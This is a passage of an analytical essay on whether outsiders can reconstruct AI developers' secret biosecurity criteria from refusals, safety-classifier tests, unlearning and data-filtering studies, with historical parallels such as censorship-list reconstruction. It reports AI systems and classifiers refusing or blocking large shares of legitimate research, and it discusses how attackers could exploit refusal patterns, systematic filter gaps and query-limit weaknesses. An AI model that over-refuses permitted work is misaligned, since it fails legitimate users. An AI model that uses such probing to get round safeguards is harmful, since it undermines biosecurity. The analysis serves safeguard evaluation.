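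Two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, made the benchmark, and at least one of its authors would benefit from looser safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describing his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration." The companies released only two example tasks and restrict access to the rest for biosecurity reasons. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies' judgment about which tasks are dangerous, much as they have to trust a developer's.

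For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio later ran 73 of the tasks through six publicly downloadable safety classifiers. The classifier that caught the most concealed hazards flagged 76 percent of them but also blocked 55 percent of the legitimate research. Another caught 9 percent of the hazards and blocked 12 percent of the legitimate research, so a block from that classifier would be slight evidence that a task was safe.

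Some classifiers also gave a category for each block, and the categories were often wrong. One classifier applied its weapons label 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to concealed hazards. An outsider who took such labels as the developer's reasons would be misled. These results may not carry over to commercial systems, which combine several safeguards. LatchBio notes that the tasks differed from what some classifiers were trained on, and it had to paste long data files into the text because the classifiers could not open them.

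In other tests, refusals matched the actual danger more closely. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task worded to hide a malicious purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, although this was a single task.

LatchBio later found that an updated version of Grok 4.6 was the only model it tested that refused more than half of the concealed hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks. Nearly all of these refusals came from the model's own reasoning. An earlier version had done worse, so a map of Grok 4.6's refusals could have gone out of date without any change in the model's name. If more systems refuse in this way, their refusals will give both attackers and critics better evidence of what is dangerous.

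### The probability that a refused request is hazardous

How much a refusal reveals about danger also depends on how common dangerous requests are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

P(hazardous | refused) = P(refused | hazardous) × P(hazardous) ÷ P(refused)

The vertical bar means "given that," so the left side is the probability that a request is hazardous given that the system refused it. Suppose 5 percent of requests are hazardous, and the system refuses 60 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it refuses 30 of the 50 hazardous ones and 285 of the 950 harmless ones. Only about 9.5 percent of the 315 refused requests are hazardous.

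The system in this example has some ability to detect hazards, since it is twice as likely to refuse a hazardous request as a harmless one. But the example assumes that only 5 percent of requests are hazardous. Harmless requests therefore outnumber hazardous ones by 19 to 1 and account for most of the refusals. The real share of hazardous requests may be much lower. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the vast majority of AI use in biology as legitimate and only a narrow slice as hazardous.

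The next table varies the assumptions.

| Requests that are hazardous | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Chance that a refused request is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 30% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 4.5% | 41% |

In the third row, the system refuses a larger share of harmless requests than of hazardous ones, as most configurations did in the BioSecBench-Refusal tests. A refused request is therefore less likely to be hazardous than an average request. In the last row, the system refuses 85 percent fewer harmless requests than in the first row and just as many hazardous ones. A refusal is then much stronger evidence of hazard, although only about two in five refused requests are hazardous.

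An observer cannot tell which of these situations applies from the overall refusal rate alone. A system that refused 31.5 percent of all requests at random would have the same rate as the system in the first row, but its refusals would be unrelated to danger. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore uses Youden's J, which in this setting is the refusal rate for hazardous requests minus the rate for harmless ones. J is 0.3 in the first row and 0 for random refusals. An outsider can calculate J only with a set of requests that someone has already sorted by danger.

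A refusal is much better evidence about the deployed boundary than about the actual hazard, because the deployed boundary consists of the decisions the system makes. If the system consistently refuses a question, the question is on the blocked side, whatever the reason. As evidence about the written criteria, a refusal falls somewhere between the two. In OpenAI's test of its biology monitor on difficult material, about a third of the flags did not match the written rules.

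The difference between the rules and the danger also affects how to read a company's error figures. Anthropic said in September 2026 that biology was among the categories where its classifiers had the lowest false positive rates. If a scientist developing a treatment asks Fable 5 about a toxin and the classifier blocks the question, it has followed a rule against dual-use toxicology. The company may well count that block as correct, though the scientist would call it a false positive. A classifier could therefore follow its rules almost perfectly even if most of the people it blocks are harmless.

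Experts also disagree about which requests are hazardous. Anthropic's September misuse report described five cases of risky research. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were essentially basic biology, according to the Greek Dnews report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. If he is right, fewer requests are hazardous than Anthropic believes, and a refusal is even weaker evidence of danger.

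The answer may also depend on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for vetted access because a system that infers a user's purpose from the conversation relies on information the user could have made up.

### Random and systematic error

An observer who suspects that a refusal was a mistake can ask the same question again. This works if the error is random, meaning it varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose the guild's assistant decides wrongly 20 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, and the observer goes by the majority of its decisions.

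| Times the observer asks | Chance that the majority decision is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 11 | 1% |

A systematic error recurs whenever the same feature is present. If the assistant blocks every question that contains the word "mirror," it will block a question about how to clean a mirror every time someone asks. Repeated blocks can make that person very confident about the deployed boundary without showing whether mirrors are dangerous.

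Real classifiers make both kinds of error. Wintermute and colleagues found that models sometimes refused a task on one run and not on another. An older filter that Anthropic built to stop help with weapons of mass destruction shows systematic error. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that the filter can block messages containing encoded text or git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code. Such strings can resemble attempts to disguise a request. A programmer who resends the same message may be blocked each time for reasons unrelated to biology.

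Asking several companies' systems can help, but only if the systems make different mistakes. In the first Bayes example, a refusal doubles the odds that a request is hazardous, raising the probability from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. If three such systems erred independently, a request that all three refused would have about a 30 percent chance of being hazardous. If all three reacted to the same words, the chance would stay at about 9.5 percent.

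The available evidence suggests that classifiers share many errors. In LatchBio's test of downloadable classifiers, five of the six blocked each of four legitimate research tasks, though not the same five every time. Each task named a disease or a technology that people associate with danger. LatchBio ran each task three times and used the majority decision, which would have removed some random errors but could not remove these. An outsider who treated agreement among the classifiers as confirmation would have become more confident in a false conclusion.

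### What an attacker or a critic can conclude

An attacker who collects refusals gets a list of mostly harmless requests. In the first Bayes example, they would need to investigate about 10 refused items on average to find a hazardous one, compared with 20 items chosen at random. An attacker without expertise still cannot tell which item to pursue. The list also leaves out 20 of the 50 hazardous requests, because the system answered them. With the more accurate system in the last row of the table, the attacker would need to investigate only two or three refused items. Refusals therefore become more useful to an attacker as the safeguards become more accurate.

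Systematic errors matter more to an attacker when they let hazardous requests through. If a filter repeatedly misses a hazard because the request sounds ordinary, anyone who comes across the gap can use it without knowing the rules or why the gap exists. A developer that finds such a gap has good reason to keep it secret until it is fixed, even if its other criteria are public.

If a system blocks a question about giraffes, which anyone can see is harmless, a critic knows from the refusal alone that the system blocks some harmless questions. To estimate how often this happens, the critic should ask many different questions instead of repeating a few. Suppose the system blocks 30 percent of harmless questions and always treats the same question the same way. Asking a random sample of 100 harmless questions once each would give an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of a chance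 error) of about 4.6 percentage points. Asking 20 questions five times each would take the same number of requests, but the standard error would be about 10 points because the repeats add no information.

Dangerous requests that the system answers are harder for a critic to study, because the critic needs hazardous test questions and experts to confirm that they are hazardous. Publishing the questions would also create a risk, so readers may have to accept a result without seeing most of the evidence for it, as in BioSecBench-Refusal.

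The critic also needs the written criteria to show that a developer has broken its own rules. If Fable 5 blocks a question about the structure of a common protein, the developer might have put the question in the safety margin on purpose, or the classifier might have mistaken it for molecular design. The critic can repeat the question to check whether the block is consistent, and ask similar questions to find out how far it extends. But both explanations can produce the same pattern of blocks, so the critic can't tell them apart without reading the rules.

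## What unlearning results, filtered models and public benchmarks reveal

Researchers who remove dangerous knowledge from a model have to describe what they removed so that others can check their results. Their papers name a target and report what the model lost, and some come with downloadable models. An outsider can study all of this without sending questions to a company that might be watching. If this material revealed the region that developers keep hidden, monitoring accounts and banning people who probe would protect very little.

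Much of this research relies on WMDP, a proxy benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and its partners released in 2024. They first tried it on models that are now far out of date, but researchers were still using it to test for hazardous knowledge in 2026.

### What WMDP tests and what it leaves out

The Center for AI Safety sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general textbook biology, which a model should keep. The highest is the hazard itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. The middle level is knowledge that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it or forms one part of it.

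WMDP tests only the middle level, because questions about general biology would not measure danger and questions about the highest level would make the test dangerous to publish. Its makers expected a model that lost the middle level to lose much of the highest too, because the highest level builds on the middle.

For the magicians' guild, the lowest level might be the history of stage magic, and the highest might be how the Glass Staircase works. The middle level would include how to hide the edge of a mirror under stage lights. The guild could publish a quiz about mirror edges to check whether an assistant knew too much, without revealing the secret of any show.

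Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions at a cost of more than $200,000. One version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, including 1,520 about biology, while later research reports a total of 3,668. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality.

A separate review looked for sensitive information. Experts flagged any question that worried them, and the makers dropped those questions immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those fields. Lawyers also advised on US export controls. The makers held back 122 biology questions in all, about 7 percent of the 1,642 they would otherwise have had.

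The published questions are grouped under topic headings, so they reveal a good deal about coverage. But the makers write that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology, so the headings are incomplete. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing area was too dangerous to name or not dangerous enough to include.

The experts also flagged questions based on their own views of the risk. A company's staff might have flagged different ones, so even someone who obtained all 122 questions would not have that company's criteria.

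### How unlearning works

The Center for AI Safety published an unlearning method along with the test. A language model converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. The method retrains the model so that its activations change on texts in the forget set and stay the same on ordinary texts, which make up the retain set.

Two quantities measure how far the model is from this goal. The forget loss is large while the model still processes the forget set much as it used to. The retain loss grows if the model starts to process ordinary texts differently. Training tries to make a weighted sum of the two as small as possible:

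L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c × h)‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over the retain set

Here M_old(x) and M_new(x) are the activations of the original and altered models on a text x, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The direction h represents not knowing the subject. To find it, the researchers tell the original model that it is a novice in the subject, then that it is an expert, and subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. c sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets how much the ordinary texts count.

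Suppose each activation is a single number. The original model gives 3 on a text about a secret trick, and c × h is −5, so the target is −2. Before training, the forget loss is (3 − (−2))², or 25, and the retain loss is 0. Training then moves the activation on the trick text to −1, but also moves the activation on an ordinary text from 1 to 1.5. The forget loss falls to 1 and the retain loss rises to 0.25. With α at 7, the value the researchers used for one of their models, the total is 2.75, which further training could still lower.

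The method removes whatever resembles the forget set, unless the retain set protects it, and the formula includes no measure of danger. A gap in an unlearned model's knowledge therefore reflects the text in those two sets, and not necessarily anyone's judgment about hazard.

In this case the target was not secret. The biology forget set consisted of published papers that the question writers had used, and researchers can register to download it. A reader can learn more about WMDP's target from the set than from experiments on the altered models.

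### What the unlearned model lost

The researchers applied the method to Yi-34B, a downloadable model with 34 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They tested it on WMDP and on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Both tests offer four answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared.

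| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 76.3% | 30.9% | 88% |
| MMLU, virology | 56.6% | 27.7% | 91% |
| MMLU, college biology | 88.2% | 81.9% | 10% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.9% | 69.0% | 8% |

The method removed most of the knowledge that WMDP measures and left most other knowledge in place. But the model lost introductory virology at least as thoroughly as the material the researchers wanted to remove. Their retain set was Wikipedia text, which did little to protect virology, and they acknowledge that the method unlearned too much.

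The same thing happened with harmless subjects. When the researchers made a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, forget international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent. Its mathematics score hardly changed when they made it forget physics. The damage to a neighboring subject depends on how closely it resembles the forget set.

An outsider with the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B could see that unlearning removed knowledge of virology and mostly spared college biology. They could not tell where the intended target ends, because the unlearned model fails on both sides of that boundary. If they assumed that every topic the unlearned model fails on is hazardous, they would conclude that introductory virology is as dangerous as anything in WMDP.

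The unlearned model's score of 30.9 percent is also lower than a person could get without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets about 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The method was supposed to make the model respond like a novice, but the low score suggests that it disrupted the model's handling of the subject altogether.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether the forgotten knowledge could be recovered from the altered model. Simple classifiers trained to read the correct answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, however, further training restored the lost knowledge. Anyone who wanted what Yi-34B knew could download the original anyway, and the original's knowledge would not show where a company draws its line.

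### What the withheld questions add

The Center for AI Safety also tested Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B on the 122 questions it had withheld. Each model scored similarly on the public and withheld questions, both before and after unlearning. The Center concludes that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for especially hazardous knowledge.

This lets developers measure dangerous knowledge without handling the most dangerous questions. It might also seem to reveal something about the withheld questions, because if a model that forgets the public questions forgets the withheld ones too, the two sets must have something in common.

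The withheld and public questions may have little in common beyond their general subject. Scores on introductory virology collapsed as well, although nobody considers it especially hazardous. Scores on any other set of questions about viruses would probably have collapsed too, so the fall on the withheld questions is weak evidence that they closely resemble the public ones. The similar scores before unlearning may show only that the two sets were about equally hard.

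The comparison is also imprecise and covers only two models. A score of about 76 percent on 122 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so the true difference between the two sets could be several points. A better check would test many models to see whether those that did best on the public questions also did best on the withheld ones.

Even a perfect correlation would not reveal the questions. A score on 122 questions can take only 123 values, so it conveys less than 7 bits of information. Four such scores, for two models before and after unlearning, convey less than 28 bits. An outsider would need more than 900 bits to pick out the 122 questions from a list of 10,000 candidates.

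Suppose the guild publishes its quiz about mirrors, withholds 20 questions about current tricks, and reports that assistants score about the same on both. An outsider learns that the withheld questions are about as hard as the published ones and probably concern stage equipment. The outsider can't tell which tricks they expose, because the scores could be the same whether the questions concern the Glass Staircase or the Paper Moon.

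WMDP reports only an average over all its withheld questions, not a decision about any particular one, so the argument that a boundary must leak does not help the outsider here.

An expert could still make good guesses from the public questions, as they could from a textbook. They would have no way to confirm a guess, because an unlearned model also fails harmless virology questions.

### Traces that unlearning leaves behind

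Most unlearning researchers disclose which model they altered and what they removed, but a company might disclose neither. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could tell from a model's answers that it had undergone unlearning.

The researchers took four downloadable models and made an unlearned version of each, targeting WMDP. They used two methods, RMU and NPO (negative preference optimization). RMU, a relative of the method described above, pushes activations on the forget set toward a fixed random list of numbers. NPO treats the forget set as examples of what the model should not say. They then collected answers from the original and unlearned versions, half to WMDP questions and half to MMLU questions, and trained a small classifier to tell the versions apart.

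The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new questions when given only the text of answers from models altered with RMU. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

| Model | WMDP questions | Unrelated MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% |

The WMDP column is unsurprising because the altered models often answered those questions with gibberish. Much like a refusal, gibberish shows the user that something is different about the topic. The result for Yi-34B on unrelated questions is more striking, because the classifier almost always recognized the altered version even though its answers read normally. For Zephyr-7B, the classifier did little better than chance on those questions.

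NPO left much clearer traces. The classifier recognized the altered Zephyr-7B at least 99 percent of the time, even on unrelated questions. Given activations instead of text, it was also nearly perfect at recognizing the RMU models.

Knowing that a model has undergone unlearning does not reveal what it forgot, so Chen and colleagues also tried to recognize whether a particular prompt belonged to the forgotten subject. They used features such as how evenly the altered model spread its probability over possible next words, and correctly classified more than 70 percent of a balanced mix of prompts.

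That accuracy would be much less useful in a real search, where most prompts would have nothing to do with the forgotten subject. Suppose the guild releases an assistant that has forgotten 10 of 1,000 families of tricks, and an outsider asks one question about each family. If the test is right 70 percent of the time, it will flag 7 of the 10 forgotten families and 297 of the other 990. The assistant will have forgotten only about 2 percent of the flagged families.

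The outsider could improve the test by asking 25 different questions about each family and taking the majority result. If the errors were independent, the test would be right about 98 percent of the time, and roughly a third of the flagged families would be forgotten ones. This would take 25,000 questions, but the outsider could run the model at home, where nobody would be counting them. Traces could therefore, in principle, expose much of what a released model's unlearning covers.

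However, the detectors had a large advantage in these experiments. Chen and colleagues had the original version of every model, knew the forget set, and used WMDP questions to train the classifier. Someone investigating a company's secret forget set would not have the set, and usually would not have the original model either.

When the researchers trained the classifier on WMDP answers alone, its accuracy on MMLU questions fell to between 52 and 61 percent for the three larger models, so it needed examples of unrelated answers as well. They also tested whether a classifier trained on one model's activations worked on other models. One trained on Zephyr-7B was right 75 to 99 percent of the time on the other three models, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B was right only 49 to 58 percent of the time. A detector trained on one model might therefore work on an unfamiliar one, but the outsider would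 not know in advance whether it would. Every model in the study had also unlearned the same public material.

Chen and colleagues warn that traces could make it easier to reverse-engineer forgotten information, because an attacker could concentrate on the models that showed them. Their main experiments detect traces but do not reconstruct a forget set. A critic could also look for traces to check whether a developer's claim to have removed hazardous knowledge from a released model was plausible.

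### Comparing filtered and unfiltered models

O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* offers a cleaner comparison because the team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered documents and some on unfiltered ones, with no later retraining to scramble their activations.

The filter started with WMDP's biology forget set, a collection of 24,453 papers. The team had another language model extract technical terms from papers in this set that would be unlikely to appear in ordinary writing. (The main text implies that the model read the whole collection, but an appendix gives the number of papers as 15,231.) A second pass kept only terms that seemed relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

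The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42 percent of the documents for the main stage of training (roughly 35 million of 410 million).

Most of those documents were probably far from the target. Other versions added the classifier check and removed only the flagged documents that scored above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removed 0.94 percent of all documents, or about one in nine of those flagged. The team chose to filter too much rather than too little, and the keyword list caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents in its tests.

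The released models include versions with strong, weak, very weak and no filters. Comparing them could show which subject the filtering affected and also help distinguish the target from the margin around it. Knowledge that the very weak filter removed is probably close to the target, while knowledge that only the strong filter removed probably belongs to the margin.

In practice the filtered and unfiltered models are hard to tell apart, because even the unfiltered model scored low. The team tested the models on 868 WMDP questions, leaving out those that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43.0 percent right and the strongly filtered model 35.4 percent. An outsider would need to ask each model roughly 640 such questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

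The 868 questions are enough to detect an effect on the subject as a whole. But they fall into six categories averaging about 145 questions each, so a difference of this size within one category could easily go unnoticed. In a second test, the model evaluated each answer without being shown the other choices. The gap was wider, at 36.3 against 24.4 percent, but an outsider would still need about 230 questions per model to detect it reliably.

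A more sensitive approach would be to compare how well both models predict the words of the same document. The filtered model should do worse on text that resembles what the filter removed. But the outsider must already have the document, so the comparison could help confirm a guess about what the filter removed but could not supply the missing text.

An outsider hardly needs the comparison for this project, because the paper explains the filtering method, prints 100 randomly chosen terms from the list, and links to the team's code. The training documents came from a public collection of web pages. Withholding the removed documents keeps people from getting a ready-made collection of text near the hazard, but it does not conceal how the filter chose those documents.

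The paired models therefore reveal a boundary that the researchers had mostly described already. They aimed the filter at WMDP, a public benchmark, instead of defining their own boundary, so someone who reconstructed the filter perfectly would have only a list of terms common in the papers behind that benchmark.

### Follow-up research in 2026

More recent work has focused on making removal harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine in general as a harmless substitute subject. They filtered out documents about it and also suppressed it throughout a model's initial training. A billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much additional text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. These results show how firmly a developer could remove a subject, but they contain no judgment about which medical knowledge is dangerous.

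Some developers of specialized biological models announce what they leave out of their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded the genomes of a broad class of viruses, and ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. Biologists already sort viruses into groups, so a developer can state such a rule in a sentence without explaining which viruses worry it most. Readers can learn from the rule what is excluded and much of where the boundary lies, but little about the reasons for it, because the rule treats harmless and dangerous members of a group alike.

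A developer of a general language model would find this harder, because ordinary prose is not already sorted into such groups. Someone has to decide whether a news article or a lecture contains too much detail, and they still need criteria to do so.

Another approach keeps the knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when the developer's server adds a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. One model can then serve both trusted users and the public. An outsider who looked for gaps in its knowledge would find refusals instead, and could learn as much from them as from any other refusals. The researchers again used WMDP to represent the hazard.

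Companies also release downloadable models that refuse some requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam declines or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. These averages cover many kinds of harm, so they do not show where Beam's boundary in biology lies, though anyone with enough computing power could probe the model without risking a ban.

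### Whether anyone has recovered a company's criteria

These studies removed knowledge that WMDP or another public source had already defined, then measured how well the removal worked. None of them recovered a commercial developer's confidential criteria, and their experiments were not designed to.

The closest thing to a reconstruction of a secret list was a by-product of building a filter. WMDP's creators had used keywords to keep sensitive papers out of their collection of general biology, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, they did not share their blocklist. The *Deep Ignorance* team therefore built its own from the papers, which WMDP's creators had already labeled by separating those behind their questions from general biology. The new list worked well as a filter, which suggests that someone with enough labeled examples can replace a secret list without seeing it. However, nobody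 outside the WMDP team could say how many terms the two lists shared.

A company that keeps its criteria secret is unlikely to supply labels or paired models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

A filtered model usually has no unfiltered twin, because the developer would have to train a second model from scratch. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* came under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the models were tiny by commercial standards. An outsider could not make the twin without the company's training data.

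With unlearning, the developer starts with the original model and may keep it. The Center for AI Safety suggests giving the public an unlearned model while approved users, such as virologists, get the original. Those users could compare the two, but if the method was as imprecise as the one that erased introductory virology, they would find much more missing than the company intended to remove. They would need the forget set to tell which losses were deliberate.

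A critic who suspects that a company's filter removed ordinary medical knowledge along with the hazards could give the company's model a medical exam. But a poor result might only mean that the model had learned medicine badly for some other reason. Without access to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, the critic could not show that the filter was responsible.

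## Who worked out other confidential lists, and how completely

Nobody has publicly recovered an AI developer's biological criteria, but developers have kept such criteria for only a few years. Governments and companies have used other secret lists for much longer, and people could see the decisions based on them. Some outsiders reconstructed large parts of those lists, while others learned only that a secret existed.

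### Censored words in China

The Chinese government does not publish the list of words that its internet filter blocks. In the 2000s, routers would break the connection when a web request contained a blocked word, so anyone could see the filter's effect by sending such a request. *ConceptDoppler* (Crandall, Zinn and colleagues, 2007) used this effect to search for blocked words from outside China.

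They could not test every word, so they chose 12 starting subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They then ranked 942,033 terms from the Chinese Wikipedia by how closely each was related to each subject, based on which terms tend to appear in the same articles. They tested the top 2,500 terms for each subject, along with 2,500 random terms for comparison.

The search found 122 blocked terms. The two best subject lists each contained more than a dozen, while the random list contained four. If the 12 subject lists had done no better than the random one, they would have found about 48.

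The random list also gives a rough estimate of how much the researchers missed. It had four blocked terms in 2,500. If the whole collection had the same rate, it would contain about 1,500, and the researchers would have found about 8 percent of them. Because this estimate rests on only four terms, the true share could be from about 3 to 30 percent. Crandall and colleagues wrote that much work remained before they could produce a nearly complete list.

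For a few terms, the researchers also found the exact rule. The filter blocked the name of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which has no obvious connection to Chinese politics. The last two characters of its Chinese name, pronounced "falen," were enough to trigger the filter. They think the censors were trying to catch alternative spellings of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. This false positive revealed part of the boundary and a likely reason for it, but only because the researchers already knew what the government objected to. They had no such explanation for the block on "conversion rate."

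A broader study followed in 2014, when someone using the pseudonym Xia Chu tested more than 30,000 terms on Microsoft's search engine Bing from both inside and outside China, using the foreign results as the uncensored baseline. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, called the study a de facto transparency report in *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*. Microsoft had not answered the group's request for an official report, but it removed some of the censorship rules after GreatFire raised the problem.

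Xia found that Bing blocked results more aggressively than Baidu, its main Chinese competitor. Quartz's *Here’s why Bing China censors this cute tank-dog* suggests that Microsoft may have blocked more than the government required because the requirements kept changing. If so, Bing's rules reflected Microsoft's guess about what the government wanted blocked.

The largest survey is *Missing Links* (2023), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It found more than 60,000 unique censorship rules across eight search platforms, though that total doesn't show how many rules it missed. Some rules removed all results, and others let selected results through. Citizen Lab says its methods determined exactly what triggered each kind of censorship, which allowed it to compare companies. It found that Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader.

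Microsoft told Fox News that it was looking into the findings and would contact the researchers. Critics used these reconstructions to pressure a company, but other people could use them too. Crandall and colleagues acknowledged that a copy of the list could help people evade the filter and that their method could help a censor block fewer harmless terms by mistake.

### Passenger profiles at American airports

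In the late 1990s, the US government introduced a computer system that compared airline passengers with a secret profile and selected some for extra checks. Officials believed criminals could easily defeat the system if they knew its details. But passengers who were checked knew the system had selected them.

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this visibility defeated the purpose of the secret. An organized group could discover that the system rated a particular member low risk, even if nobody in the group knew why. They concluded that a secret profile was less secure than choosing passengers at random.

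This was a mathematical argument supported by simulations, not a record of what any group had done. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) point out that it assumes an unlimited supply of group members whom the system rates independently, that a person's rating stays the same, and that the group will go ahead whatever it learns.

They show that probing can make an attack less likely to succeed if the last assumption is false. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60 percent chance of being rated high risk. An attack succeeds 15 percent of the time if the attacker is rated high risk and 80 percent of the time if rated low risk. An attacker who doesn't know their rating therefore succeeds 41 percent of the time (0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%). One who learns it by probing first, and gives up if it is high, succeeds 32 percent of the time (0.4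 × 80%).

But the example assumes that the attacker is alone. If there were two members and the system rated them independently, the chance that at least one was low risk would be 64 percent, and the overall chance of success would rise to about 51 percent. Martonosi and Barnett also find that better basic screening for every passenger might reduce the danger more than a better profile would. Basic screening also doesn't depend on keeping a profile secret.

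Chakrabarti and Strauss pieced together a general account of the system from news articles, interviews, congressional records and software prototypes, but they did not recover the profile. They could say from published sources that the system flagged between 3 and 8 percent of passengers, although the exact figure was confidential.

A critic's own experience at the airport could not have shown whether the profile discriminated by race or religion. The commission that recommended profiling wanted the aviation agency to consult the Department of Justice periodically to prevent such discrimination. The public could not see the criteria, so it had to rely on officials to review them.

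### Hazard lists for DNA orders

Many companies that make custom DNA check orders against a list of known hazards. SecureDNA is a free screening system that keeps its list secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain that it splits each order into short pieces and turns each into a scrambled code. The database compares these codes with those of known hazards without handling the order or the hazards in readable form. The designers intended that nobody would know the complete list.

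They give two reasons for hiding it. Leaked criteria would help people evade screening, and adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would draw attention to the threat. SecureDNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology*, an early description of the project, proposed that a minimum number of experts could agree to add such a threat without informing anyone else.

A customer can still learn a good deal from a rejected order. The system accepts an order, issues an alert or denies it. If the order matches a publicly known hazard, the system also shows which parts match. When Baum and colleagues described the system, its list contained only public hazards, so every denial came with this explanation. The same explanation for an unpublished hazard would reveal the secret. A denial without an explanation would still suggest that someone considered the sequence dangerous, although the customer must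 already have had the sequence to order it.

These denials seem to be much better evidence of danger than an AI system's refusals. In a test on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, the system denied 0.41 percent of genes, and its designers found that every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. However, the designers ran the test themselves, and a close relative of a hazard may not be dangerous.

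A flagged order can also draw attention to the customer. NIST, the US standards agency, placed 12 test orders with DNA providers, which followed up on nine of them before supplying the sequences. A customer who learns something from these questions also has to give the provider information.

No reconstruction of SecureDNA's list appears to be public. The system limits and monitors users' queries and periodically replaces some entries on the list. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, note that replacing entries protects only the ones that change. They also found a weakness that could have let someone bypass the query limits, which a later version of the software fixed.

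Those researchers were legitimate critics, and they could find the weakness despite the list's secrecy because SecureDNA publishes most of its code. But they did not evaluate the biological judgments behind the list. When they reported the weakness, the SecureDNA team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team said secrecy mattered mainly for the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues still considered keeping the list secret an important goal.

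The coverage of other DNA screening lists is less secret. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* describes an industry consortium's database of organisms and sequences subject to regulation or licensing. Anyone can read those rules to see roughly what the database includes.

Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, reports in the slides *DNA synthesis screening* that people who reviewed a study before publication disagreed widely about what counted as an information hazard. The most cautious reviewers often had an outsized influence, because researchers tended to remove material until everyone was satisfied. A list compiled this way could reflect one reviewer's caution more than a shared judgment about danger.

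### The silence about nuclear fission

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, noticed that articles about nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

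American silence about his own discovery was another clue. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, quotes Igor Golovin, a supporter of the Soviet nuclear work, as saying that the silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flyorov inferred the secret's subject and general purpose from the missing articles, but he could not learn from them how to build a weapon.

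Soviet physicists already knew the basic science. The February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* explained that recent research, most of it published abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction in uranium. The later silence from abroad was evidence that other countries considered the subject important enough to hide.

The effect of Flyorov's inference is unclear. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's decision to start a small weapons program in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports about the British and American work. With those reports, the Soviet government did not have to rely on missing articles.

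### How much outsiders recovered

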